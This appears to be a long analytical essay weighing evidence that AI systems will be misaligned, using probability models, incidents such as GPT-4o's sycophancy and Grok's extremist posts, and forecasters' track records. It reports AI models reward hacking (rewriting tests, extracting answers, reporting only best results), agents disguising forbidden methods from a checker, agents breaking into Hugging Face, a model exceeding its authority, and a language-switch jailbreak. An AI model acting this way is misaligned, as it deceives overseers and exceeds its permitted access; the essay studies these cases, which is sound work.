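Before we observe how a system behaves, the possible changes in our confidence that AI systems will be misaligned must balance, weighted by how likely each is. A defender of the claim can reasonably treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for it and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but he can't count every bad case in his favour and treat good behaviour as no evidence at all.

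Critics have to be just as careful about what "harmless" means. If it means only that no AI has been caught plotting to kill everyone, the standard is very low. Today's systems couldn't carry out such a plot, and many misaligned goals wouldn't require one, so the right figure for that record is close to 1. A record with no dangerous unintended behaviour would be much stronger evidence, but AI systems no longer have one, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. How much of the break-in came from the agents' goals is a separate question.

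Barnett and his co-authors also say that the bad behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is rare, and human rather than alien. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems have fundamentally alien motives, but the misalignment claim doesn't depend on that idea. A commenter on the essay argued that a single human who became superintelligent would also be a serious danger, probably because of ordinary selfishness.

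Critics also cannot treat each year without harm as an independent test, because a system that was too weak to do harm last year, or had a reason to behave, is quite likely to be in the same position this year. If the years were independent, and misaligned systems had a 0.7 chance of staying harmless in each one, three years without harm would lower the probability of the misalignment claim from 0.30 to about 0.13. If those conditions persist, however, the second and third years add little evidence until the systems become more capable or developers give them more access.

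## Asking whether careless development makes misaligned systems more likely

The calculation that left the misalignment claim at 0.30 depends on the assumption that careless developers are no more likely than careful ones to build a misaligned system, which many people would doubt. A company that rushes its releases and neglects containment may also put little work into giving its AI the intended goals. If it does, its carelessness is evidence about the goals of its AI systems, and the critics are wrong to treat the institutional claim as irrelevant to the misalignment claim.

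This objection is sound, but it concerns the systems that companies build and doesn't show that alignment is intrinsically hard. A bridge may collapse because nobody knows how to span such a wide gorge, or because the builder saved money on steel. Learning that the builder is stingy should make us worry more about the bridge, but it gives us no reason to think the gorge is harder to span. Likewise, learning that developers are careless could make us expect more misaligned systems without making us think alignment is harder.

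### A model of difficulty and effort

Suppose alignment difficulty and alignment effort are both measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and a system is misaligned whenever the difficulty exceeds the effort. Suppose also that every level of difficulty is equally likely, since nobody knows the true one. A developer whose effort is 7 then fails only if the difficulty is between 7 and 10, which has a probability of 0.3. Reducing the effort to 4 raises the probability of failure to 0.6.

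Someone who believed the effort was 7 and learns that it is 4 should therefore double her estimate of the probability that the system will be misaligned. Her beliefs about difficulty stay the same, evenly spread with an average of 5.

She probably wasn't sure about the effort beforehand, which makes the change smaller. Suppose she thought there was a 0.8 chance that developers were careless, with an effort of 4, and a 0.2 chance that they were careful, with an effort of 7. Her initial estimate of misalignment is then

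0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

and it rises to 0.60 when she learns that they are careless. The likelihood ratio for the misalignment claim is about 1.28. Carelessness is evidence for misalignment after all, though a person who already expected it learns little.

The result also depends on what she believes about difficulty. Dropping from 7 to 4 matters only if the difficulty is between those two numbers. If it is below 4, the careless developer succeeds anyway, and if it is above 7, the careful one fails too.

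| Where the difficulty could be | Chance of misalignment at effort 7 | Chance at effort 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Thorstad, the reviewer who gave Carlsmith's alignment difficulty premise a probability of 0.1%, holds a view close to the top row, while Soares, who gave a similar premise 95%, is close to the bottom row. Neither has much reason to change his mind about misalignment when companies turn out to be careless. Evidence of carelessness matters most to people who think alignment is achievable but only with serious effort.

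The model also assumes that we have observed low alignment effort, but the best-confirmed forecasts were about broad access. A company can give its AI broad access and still work hard on how it behaves, since customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files. Suppose alignment effort is 4 at 60% of the companies that grant broad access and at 40% of those that don't, and 7 at all the others. The chance of a misaligned system is then 0.48 at a company that grants broad access and 0.42 at one that doesn't, a difference of only six percentage points.

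Racing affects effort more directly. A company that releases a model a month earlier has a month less to find out what is wrong with it.

### The argument over past failures

Knowing how hard alignment has been so far would help us decide which row of the table to believe. AI systems have misbehaved often enough in the last few years to provide some evidence, but people interpret it in opposite ways.

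Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfavourably in Asterisk Magazine, and Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In the comments underneath, a commenter summarised what they took to be the book's main argument, that AI systems have repeatedly got past people's safeguards and there is little reason to expect people to get it right this time. Collier replied that this emphasised human fallibility.

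The commenter strongly disagreed. Past failures might lead us to expect future ones either because the people working on the problem were incompetent or because the problem is hard. The commenter was sure it was the second. Many of their smartest friends had worked on the problem for years.

In the next reply, which is apparently hers since it continues her side of the conversation, Collier said that there weren't many cases in which people had failed to align an existing system because the task was too technically hard. Companies had fixed some failures, such as the hostile outbursts of "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Others followed predictably from clashing incentives at the company. A little work with current techniques would probably fix most of the rest, since some existing models already misbehaved much less than others. She concluded that on this record we have little to fear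 technically, but that people may still get alignment wrong through "power-seeking or maybe just laziness".

The model shows how the two sides could look at the same failures and disagree. If a developer whose effort was 4 produces a misaligned system, the difficulty must be above 4, and our average estimate of it rises from 5 to 7. If a developer whose effort was 7 fails, the average rises to 8.5. A failure is much stronger evidence of difficulty when the developer tried hard. After a failure at an effort of 4, there is still an even chance that an effort of 7 would have been enough.

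Collier's reading also supports the misalignment claim, because a system that is misaligned due to its developer's laziness is still misaligned. The two readings differ over the remedy. If laziness is the cause, regulation or better incentives might be enough, but if the problem is hard, even a diligent company would fail until somebody makes a scientific advance.

### Flattery, Hitler and cheating on tests

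On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company scores a model's answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

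OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off. But none of the company's pre-release evaluations tested for sycophancy, their results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when other metrics looked good.

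This fits Collier's reading quite well. OpenAI knew about the problem, had no test for it and overrode the people who noticed something. It could undo the damage in days by restoring an old version. But it could do that without knowing how to make a model that isn't sycophantic, and OpenAI wrote that choosing the right reward signals is difficult.

In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI employee who had spent several months researching sycophancy, and was speaking personally, doubted that anyone understands its cause. The leading explanation is that models learn to please the people who rate them. If so, training a model harder towards what raters prefer should make it more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023, only one of three kinds of sycophancy rose in one test, and two of three in another. The model was also quite sycophantic before reinforcement learning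 began. OpenAI may well be right about what made the April update worse than its predecessor, but that wouldn't explain why the tendency existed at all.

OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback, too early to know whether its new checks worked. In 2026, sycophancy was still among the failures that Anthropic's researchers were trying to reduce in other models.

The second case, Grok, looks more like plain carelessness. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to an update made at about 11 p.m. the night before. The update restored outdated instructions about how to treat other people's posts, and Grok began to echo those posts, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old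 code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new instructions.

According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, one of the outdated instructions was "You tell it like it is". xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the holiday weekend before the incident, telling the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought that Grok's instructions and training had probably both contributed to the incident. She described four incidents in which Grok had posted false or offensive things, though their causes may have differed.

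xAI insisted that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement that appears in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is a convenient thing for the maker of the model to say. It may be true that the model itself hadn't changed, and in that case the new instructions explain why the trouble began that night. But a model that starts praising Hitler when someone tells it to be blunt and shows it some nasty posts was not very securely aligned beforehand. The incident is good evidence that xAI was careless and weaker evidence that its model's good behaviour was fragile. It says very little about how hard it would have been to build a sturdier one.

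The third case is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the rule that scores its work without doing the task. For example, a programmer asks for code that passes a set of tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead. A model learns to do this because training rewards a high score, which only approximates what the developer wanted.

A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* told Collier that reward hacking was one of the best examples of alignment being "actually pretty tricky". The commenter wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had all done it egregiously, and that the companies knew before release but couldn't solve it quickly enough. They also had a commercial reason to fix it, the commenter wrote, because it caused problems for customers. But the commenter added that reward hacking had since become less severe, and did not think it showed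 that alignment is extremely hard. Collier, who again appears to be the one replying, answered that companies could solve reward hacking if they tried but weren't making it a priority.

A company may fail to fix a problem quickly enough because the problem is hard, because the deadline is too close, or both. A company that is racing sets close deadlines. To say more, we would have to know how many people worked on the problem and for how long.

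Reward hacking has clearly come back, unlike the April version of GPT-4o. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had recently learned that Claude can cheat by extracting test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. If Marcus is right that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, that was reward hacking too. Reward hacking is better evidence of difficulty than either of the other two cases because it has returned over several generations of models, at companies that lose money by it.

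### What happens when somebody does try

None of these companies ran an experiment to measure what difference working harder on a failure would make. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since come close in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. The ten included sycophancy, deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Kirchner works at Anthropic, which makes the model that powered the agents.

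For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

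They measured a method's success by how much it closed the gap to a perfect score. If a model behaves honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, because a model can do well on a benchmark by having learned it. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they worked for nearly all the failures in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

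Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The most relevant result for developers comes from a larger model. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

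If 60 hours of work can achieve so much, companies that leave known failures in their products can't easily blame the difficulty of the problem. That supports Collier's argument and also weakens the connection between racing and misalignment, because a company in a hurry could still spend 60 hours on the work.

There are several reasons for caution, however. Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, so the comparison with 72% overstates how well it did. Even the released model, on which Anthropic had presumably spent far more effort, fell 28 percentage points short of a perfect score. Sycophancy, which OpenAI appeared to fix within a few days, also proved hard to reduce. When the researchers reran their standard system on it to see which parts of the system mattered, the system closed only 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another, though on a very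 small model.

The agents themselves also did some reward hacking, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of those cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the program that checked its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. Since the checks rely partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, a more secretive agent might be harder to catch.

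Perhaps the most important limitation, which appears in the paper's title, is that the agents could work on these failures because somebody had already described them and built a way to measure them. When the agents trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even a tireless automated researcher would have had no score to improve.

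### Whether success carries over to stronger systems

Harms and others at MIRI can accept all of these results and still expect alignment to fail. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms agrees that studying present systems is useful, but compares superintelligence to an asteroid that we have only one chance to deflect, however much engineers learn from earlier space missions. He also suggests that a weak AI might hold off on seizing power simply because it would gain nothing by trying, which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn.

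A commenter there quotes a small example, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, of a fix that didn't carry over. In late 2022, companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users were still finding that asking in Portuguese helped.

Collier answers that the book's position is inconsistent. If the dangerous AI in its story does the same things as Claude and ChatGPT, but more intensely, then what people learn by studying those models should help them contain it. Another participant added that if progress is gradual, developers can fix each model's faults in the next one, as they did after Sydney, so no single release has to be perfect. This works only as long as every failure is small enough to survive and companies use the time that gradual progress gives them, which depends on how careful they are.

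More capable systems might be harder to align. Suppose that greater capability adds 3 to the difficulty in the model, so that it ranges from 3 to 13. A careful developer whose effort is still 7 then has a 0.6 chance of building a misaligned system, the same as the careless developer had before. Effort has to grow as fast as difficulty to keep that chance from rising. Chen and colleagues think this could be hard, because the worst failures may appear only when an AI works on something for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than half an hour, and alignment research could fall behind the research that makes models more capable.

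Feasible tests could provide some of the useful evidence. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks, which a company would put a new model through. If the old behaviour came back, the fixes were shallow. Another test would be to train a model on the ten known failures and look for an eleventh that nobody had mentioned to the agents.

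Researchers could also widen the capability gap between the AI that does the aligning and the one it aligns. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158, so Sonnet 5's success is little evidence that an AI could supervise a system far more capable than itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addresses this problem more directly. Its AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. If such methods kept working as the gap grew, that would be a good reason to expect present success to carry over to more capable systems.

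A different kind of evidence would help resolve the dispute between Collier and her critic: a case where a developer made fixing a failure its top priority, had plenty of time and still couldn't fix it. GPT-6.1 Astra might be an example. OpenAI shelved the model because it kept exceeding its authority, even after the company had paused training over similar behaviour. But a few weeks of extra caution during a race is a weak test of how hard alignment is, and companies rarely publish how much they spend on making their models behave.

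## Deciding how much the forecasters' record should count

Nobody has run a good test of how hard alignment is, so people often judge the misalignment claim partly by who makes it. A few writers expected AI companies to race and to connect their systems to the world when hardly anyone else was thinking about the subject. If they were right about that, perhaps they reason well about AI in general, and their other claims deserve more belief. Residents of the desert town would be reasoning the same way if they dug for gold because the newcomer had been right about the snow.

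This argument can work even if careless companies are no more likely than careful ones to build misaligned AI. But it requires that the writers' correct forecasts about companies show they are reliable, and that they are also reliable when they forecast the goals of AI systems.

### From the forecast to the forecaster

The philosophical case starts with a thought experiment in Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). One person watches 99 coin tosses, reads back the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss. Her first 99 predictions are correct, and she also predicted heads for the 100th. Both have asserted the same 100 results, and the evidence from the coin is the same. Yet people he asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to one in the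 second.

They reasoned that the second person must have some way of predicting the coin. If she were guessing, her chance of getting 99 tosses right would be one in 2⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Each correct call doubles the odds that she has a perfect method, so even someone who initially put those odds at one to a billion should be convinced well before the 99th toss.

Maher then proved the point for a simplified case in which a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. If we knew which it was, it would make no difference whether its user had seen the first 99 results. Prediction counts for more only because we don't know, and success is evidence about the method. The proof also needs some assumptions about how the prediction was set up. These would fail if an experimenter tossed the coin in secret, let people see the first 99 results if the 100th was heads, and made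 them guess all 100 if it was tails. Somebody who guessed 99 correctly and then said "heads" would be certain to be wrong.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the 62 elements in his table of 1871 by atomic weight and said that three gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical. When John Newlands had tried something similar in 1866, someone asked him whether he had considered putting the elements in alphabetical order. But after others discovered the first two of Mendeleev's missing elements, gallium and scandium, chemists expected to find the third. An increase from 62 known elements to 64 is too small to explain their new confidence. Maher argues that they had come to trust Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns.

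Historians dispute how much Mendeleev's predictions mattered. Clark Glymour, reviewing a later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that textbooks cited the periodic table more often as the predictions came true. But the Royal Society didn't mention the predictions in its citation for Mendeleev's medal.

In *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), the philosopher Eric Barnes asks the reader to choose between two financial advisers who give equally detailed explanations of the last five years of prices. One wrote his explanation before the five years began, and the other wrote hers afterwards. Most people would rather hire the first. Barnes calls this a paradox because the life story of the person who proposed a theory doesn't seem like something that could make the theory more likely to be true.

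His solution relies on what he calls endorsement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. Someone endorses a theory by publicly giving it a probability high enough that the theory's success would add to their credibility. A person who can't check all the evidence may reasonably treat endorsements as evidence and give them more weight when the endorser's predictions come true. The philosopher Roger White compares the theorist to an archer, for whom hitting the target is a sign of good aim unless somebody painted the target around the arrow after it landed.

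Barnes also thinks that a scientist's endorsement of a theory is some evidence for it even before any prediction succeeds, since a competent scientist wouldn't endorse a theory without good reason. Glymour found this "rather worse than unconvincing", because scientists have often endorsed theories on what later looked like insufficient evidence. He thought Barnes's argument about what to believe after a prediction succeeds was much better. By this standard, Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will have dangerous goals is weak evidence that it will, and a successful forecast is a better reason to listen to him.

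Marc Lange's objection to Maher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, may matter most for AI. Suppose the 99 tosses had alternated between heads and tails. We would expect the pattern to continue whether somebody had predicted the tosses or merely read them back. Lange concluded that our confidence should depend on whether something ties the parts of a hypothesis together or the hypothesis is an arbitrary collection of claims. A random-looking list of tosses seems arbitrary until someone correctly predicts most of it.

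The early writers' claims about companies are only loosely connected to their claims about AI goals. Finney expected companies to release AI quickly because it would be profitable, and he didn't need a theory of how training affects an AI to predict that. Gwern's forecast that agents would displace tools gives the defenders better support. The forecast rested partly on the technical claim that an AI learns better when it can choose its own data and actions, so its success is some evidence that Gwern understands both AI and markets.

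### What one success is worth

Suppose you think there is a 0.3 chance that these authors are reliable about AI. You would give the misalignment claim a probability of 0.7 if they are and 0.2 if they aren't. Before you know how developers behave, your overall probability is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

Suppose also that reliable authors' forecasts of conduct come true with probability 0.95. The forecasts then succeed. How much this tells you about the authors depends on how likely unreliable authors were to be right. If companies were very likely to behave this way, unreliable authors would have had, say, a 0.8 chance of being right as well. The probability that the authors are reliable becomes

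(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

and the misalignment claim rises to 0.34 × 0.7 + 0.66 × 0.2, or about 0.37. If the conduct was surprising, replace the 0.8 with 0.3.

| | Authors are reliable | Misalignment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| After a success that was likely anyway (0.8) | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| After a surprising success (0.3) | 0.58 | 0.49 |

A confirmed forecast about companies can make the misalignment claim more probable without being direct evidence about AI. The example assumes that it does so only by changing how reliable you think the authors are. Even if you became certain that they were reliable, your probability for the claim would rise only to 0.7, because reliable people make mistakes.

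The surprising success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2. That is weaker evidence than calling two coin tosses correctly, which has a ratio of 4. The unsurprising success has a ratio of about 1.2, which is worth roughly a quarter of a toss. For the forecast about broad access, the history of commercial software suggests that the ratio is closer to 1.2 than to 3.2.

The example also assumes that authors who are reliable about companies are equally reliable about AI goals. Suppose instead that only half of them are reliable about AI goals, along with about 21% of the other authors. Your starting probability that the forecasters are reliable about AI goals is still 0.3, but the surprising success raises the probability of the misalignment claim to only 0.39, compared with 0.49 before. Most of the disagreement about the forecasters' record should therefore be about how well skill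 carries over from one subject to the other.

### Whether accuracy carries over

Correctly predicting an extreme outcome can even be a sign of poor judgment overall. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) examined forecasts that economists gave The Wall Street Journal between July 2002 and July 2005. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments.

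For example, suppose something extreme happens on 20 out of 1,000 occasions. A careful forecaster predicts it 10 times and is right 5 times. A wild one predicts it 200 times and is right 12 times. The wild forecaster has more than twice as many famous successes but, counting both false alarms and missed events, has been wrong 196 times, compared with 20 for the careful one. If all you know about a forecaster is that they correctly predicted one extreme event, they are probably the wild one.

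This is awkward for the defenders. Predicting companies' carelessness earned little credit if that carelessness was to be expected. If it was a surprising, extreme outcome, predicting it would normally earn more, but we then have to ask how many other extreme outcomes the same people predicted. That is a problem for anyone who regularly expects disaster, but not for Finney, because his forecast was rather mild.

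Economic forecasts are quite different from arguments about AI, though. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict world events, has more relevant evidence. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts answered short-term questions and estimated the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100, then debated their answers in teams. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

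The institute scored the short-term questions in a 2025 follow-up. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. Accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with estimates of long-term risk.

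A forecaster's accuracy about the near future therefore didn't indicate whether they were worried or relaxed about extinction. This makes it harder for either side to cite a good record as support. But it doesn't show that accuracy fails to carry over to long-term questions, because nobody can yet score those answers, and either group of accurate forecasters may turn out to be right.

One of the tournament's questions allows a direct comparison with Yudkowsky. In 2022, Paul Christiano recorded a bet with him about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16%, and superforecasters in the tournament 2.3%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in favour of Yudkowsky over Christiano, and of about 7 over the superforecasters.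 This result is more relevant to AI than a forecast about companies, but it's only one question, and it concerns AI's capabilities rather than its goals.

### The misses

Yudkowsky has made many other predictions about technology. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collected several that he thought reflected badly on Yudkowsky's judgment. Garfinkel, who also reviewed Carlsmith's argument, wrote the post because he thought Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom frightened newcomers too much.

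Two of the predictions clearly failed. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, sometime between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute began designing a programming language to build it with.

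The most important example is less clear-cut. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture a small team in a basement, with little computing power, using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. Garfinkel thinks AI progress since then is strong evidence against this picture, because it has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson had stressed such inputs more than Yudkowsky did, but he also praised a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

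These forecasts are better evidence about the misalignment claim than the forecasts about companies, because they concern how a powerful technology will develop. A person who is good at predicting businesses and bad at predicting technology would have this record. However, none of these forecasts is about AI goals, and the mistake in the plan to build an AI by about 2010 was not excessive pessimism. Yudkowsky later said those early plans went wrong because they ignored how difficult and important alignment is.

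Failed predictions can quickly cancel the credit an author gains from a successful one. Suppose a reliable author is half as likely as an unreliable one to make a particular failed prediction. After the surprising success in the earlier example, one such failure lowers the probability of the misalignment claim from 0.49 to 0.40. A second, independent failure lowers it to 0.33, below its starting value.

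Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's post in the comments. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. He thought it more telling that a whole community had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade. He agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still take his way of seeing the problem very seriously.

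Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually good probabilities. He later wrote that the first person to take an idea seriously may have been first because they were too confident, and may have become attached to the idea. Another commenter gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, but if the probability is below 50%, it makes a difference in more than half of futures.

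Ngo's view seems right for deciding what to read. Someone who raised important questions twenty years before other people deserves attention even if half his answers were wrong. But Garfinkel's distinction matters more for deciding how much that person's belief in the misalignment claim should raise ours, because having good ideas first isn't the quality that moved the claim from 0.35 to 0.49 in the example.

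Some commenters also pointed out that Soares, who joined the field later, reached nearly the same conclusions. Others replied that he would hardly have become head of Yudkowsky's institute if he had disagreed. People who learned an argument from each other and work together don't each provide independent evidence for it.

### Choosing which forecasts to count

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had used the ones that came immediately to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. A commenter noticed that the two clearest misses both came from the very start of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't show a pattern across his whole career.

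Defenders often do the opposite and select the predictions that were confirmed. The forum question that drew the answer about letting the AI out of the box asked only for confirmed predictions, so anyone who answered it as asked would have left out nanotechnology.

Such selection can have an enormous effect. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 yes-or-no predictions and gets 10 right, and we want to know whether he is skilled, and right 80% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 in favour of skill, and each failure a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

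| Predictions we hear about | Likelihood ratio for skill |
|---|---|
| The 10 successes only | about 110 |
| The 10 failures only | about 1 / 9,500 |
| All 20 | about 1 / 87 |

An admirer could make him look brilliant with an accurate list of his predictions, and a critic could make him look hopeless with another, even though he did exactly as well as a guesser would expect to. A reader who knows that a list is selected shouldn't multiply the ratios, and should ask how many other predictions the person made.

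Scientists face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were bound to appear by chance. Someone who searches thousands of old mailing-list messages for resemblances to the present will also find a few by chance, especially if they decide what counts as a resemblance after reading the messages.

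Selection also affects which people we hear about. If 100 people each guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. Those three may publicize their method, and few people will remember the others.

### Assessments made in 2026

Some of the more favourable assessments came from people who had changed their minds. One journalist attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote at the time that he worried AI was distracting a valuable movement from global poverty. In 2026 he said that he had been badly wrong and now had much more trust in the people who had predicted transformative AI. He had wrongly assumed that if the danger were real, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would have been preparing for it.

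He is not neutral, because he now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which pays for AI safety work. His main point was that these people had been open to AI becoming hugely important and had been right to bet their careers on it. Someone could have made that bet and still expected AI to have good goals. He also said that the community disagrees about a great deal, and he mentioned another group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation had turned out much worse. Finney and the young Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, so whether early AI safety has a good record may depend on whether one counts those messages as part of it.

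In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, another long-standing participant tried a more systematic method by asking Anthropic's Claude models to grade four documents. By his summary, the models judged Yudkowsky's draft of 2006 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. The third document, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The models found that some of these tendencies had appeared, though in AI systems unlike the ones Omohundro expected. They rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the fourth document, a conversation from 2013.

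The request for grades at least covered failures as well as successes. But the man who commissioned the grades had not vetted them, and the models had information about how things had turned out, so hindsight could have influenced their grades as it influenced Fischhoff's students. One participant in the 2013 conversation, Dario Amodei, now runs the company that makes the models. "The shape of the problem" also covers both the institutional claim and the misalignment claim, so we can't tell which claim a good grade reflects.

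Someone who reread *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in 2026 gave a less favourable assessment. In that 2022 list, Yudkowsky gave 43 reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. The reader agreed with most of the individual points but came away much less impressed. Many of them apply only to "sufficiently powerful" AI, and Yudkowsky hadn't said how powerful that is. The reader thought Christiano, in his reply the same year, had better anticipated how companies would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and how it would first speed up research by working alongside people.

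Yudkowsky usually answers that one can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. That is sometimes true. For example, we can be sure that an ice cube will melt in a warm room without knowing what shape it will have in five minutes. But if a theory makes no predictions about the next few years, what happens in those years can't add to its author's record. The reader also noted that other people, who disagreed about the eventual outcome, had predicted the steps toward it fairly well.

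The discussion that followed made the contrast look smaller. One commenter thought Christiano was only slightly ahead, and mentioned the lost bet on the mathematical olympiad. Christiano had also reportedly become less confident in his best-known forecast, now giving only a 40% chance that economic output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Others argued that the reader had misunderstood several points, or had judged claims about superintelligence by the behaviour of much weaker models.

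None of these assessments adds much support for the misalignment claim. The successes common to all of them concern how important AI would become and how people would respond to it. The forecasters have a mixed record on how AI itself would work, and those forecasts are the most similar to the misalignment claim.

### Forecasters who changed the outcome

Weather forecasters can't affect the weather, but writers who warned that companies would race to build AI may have helped cause the race, because the founders of those companies read them. In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but there is other evidence that fear of AI encouraged people to build it. In 2015, he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity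 almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

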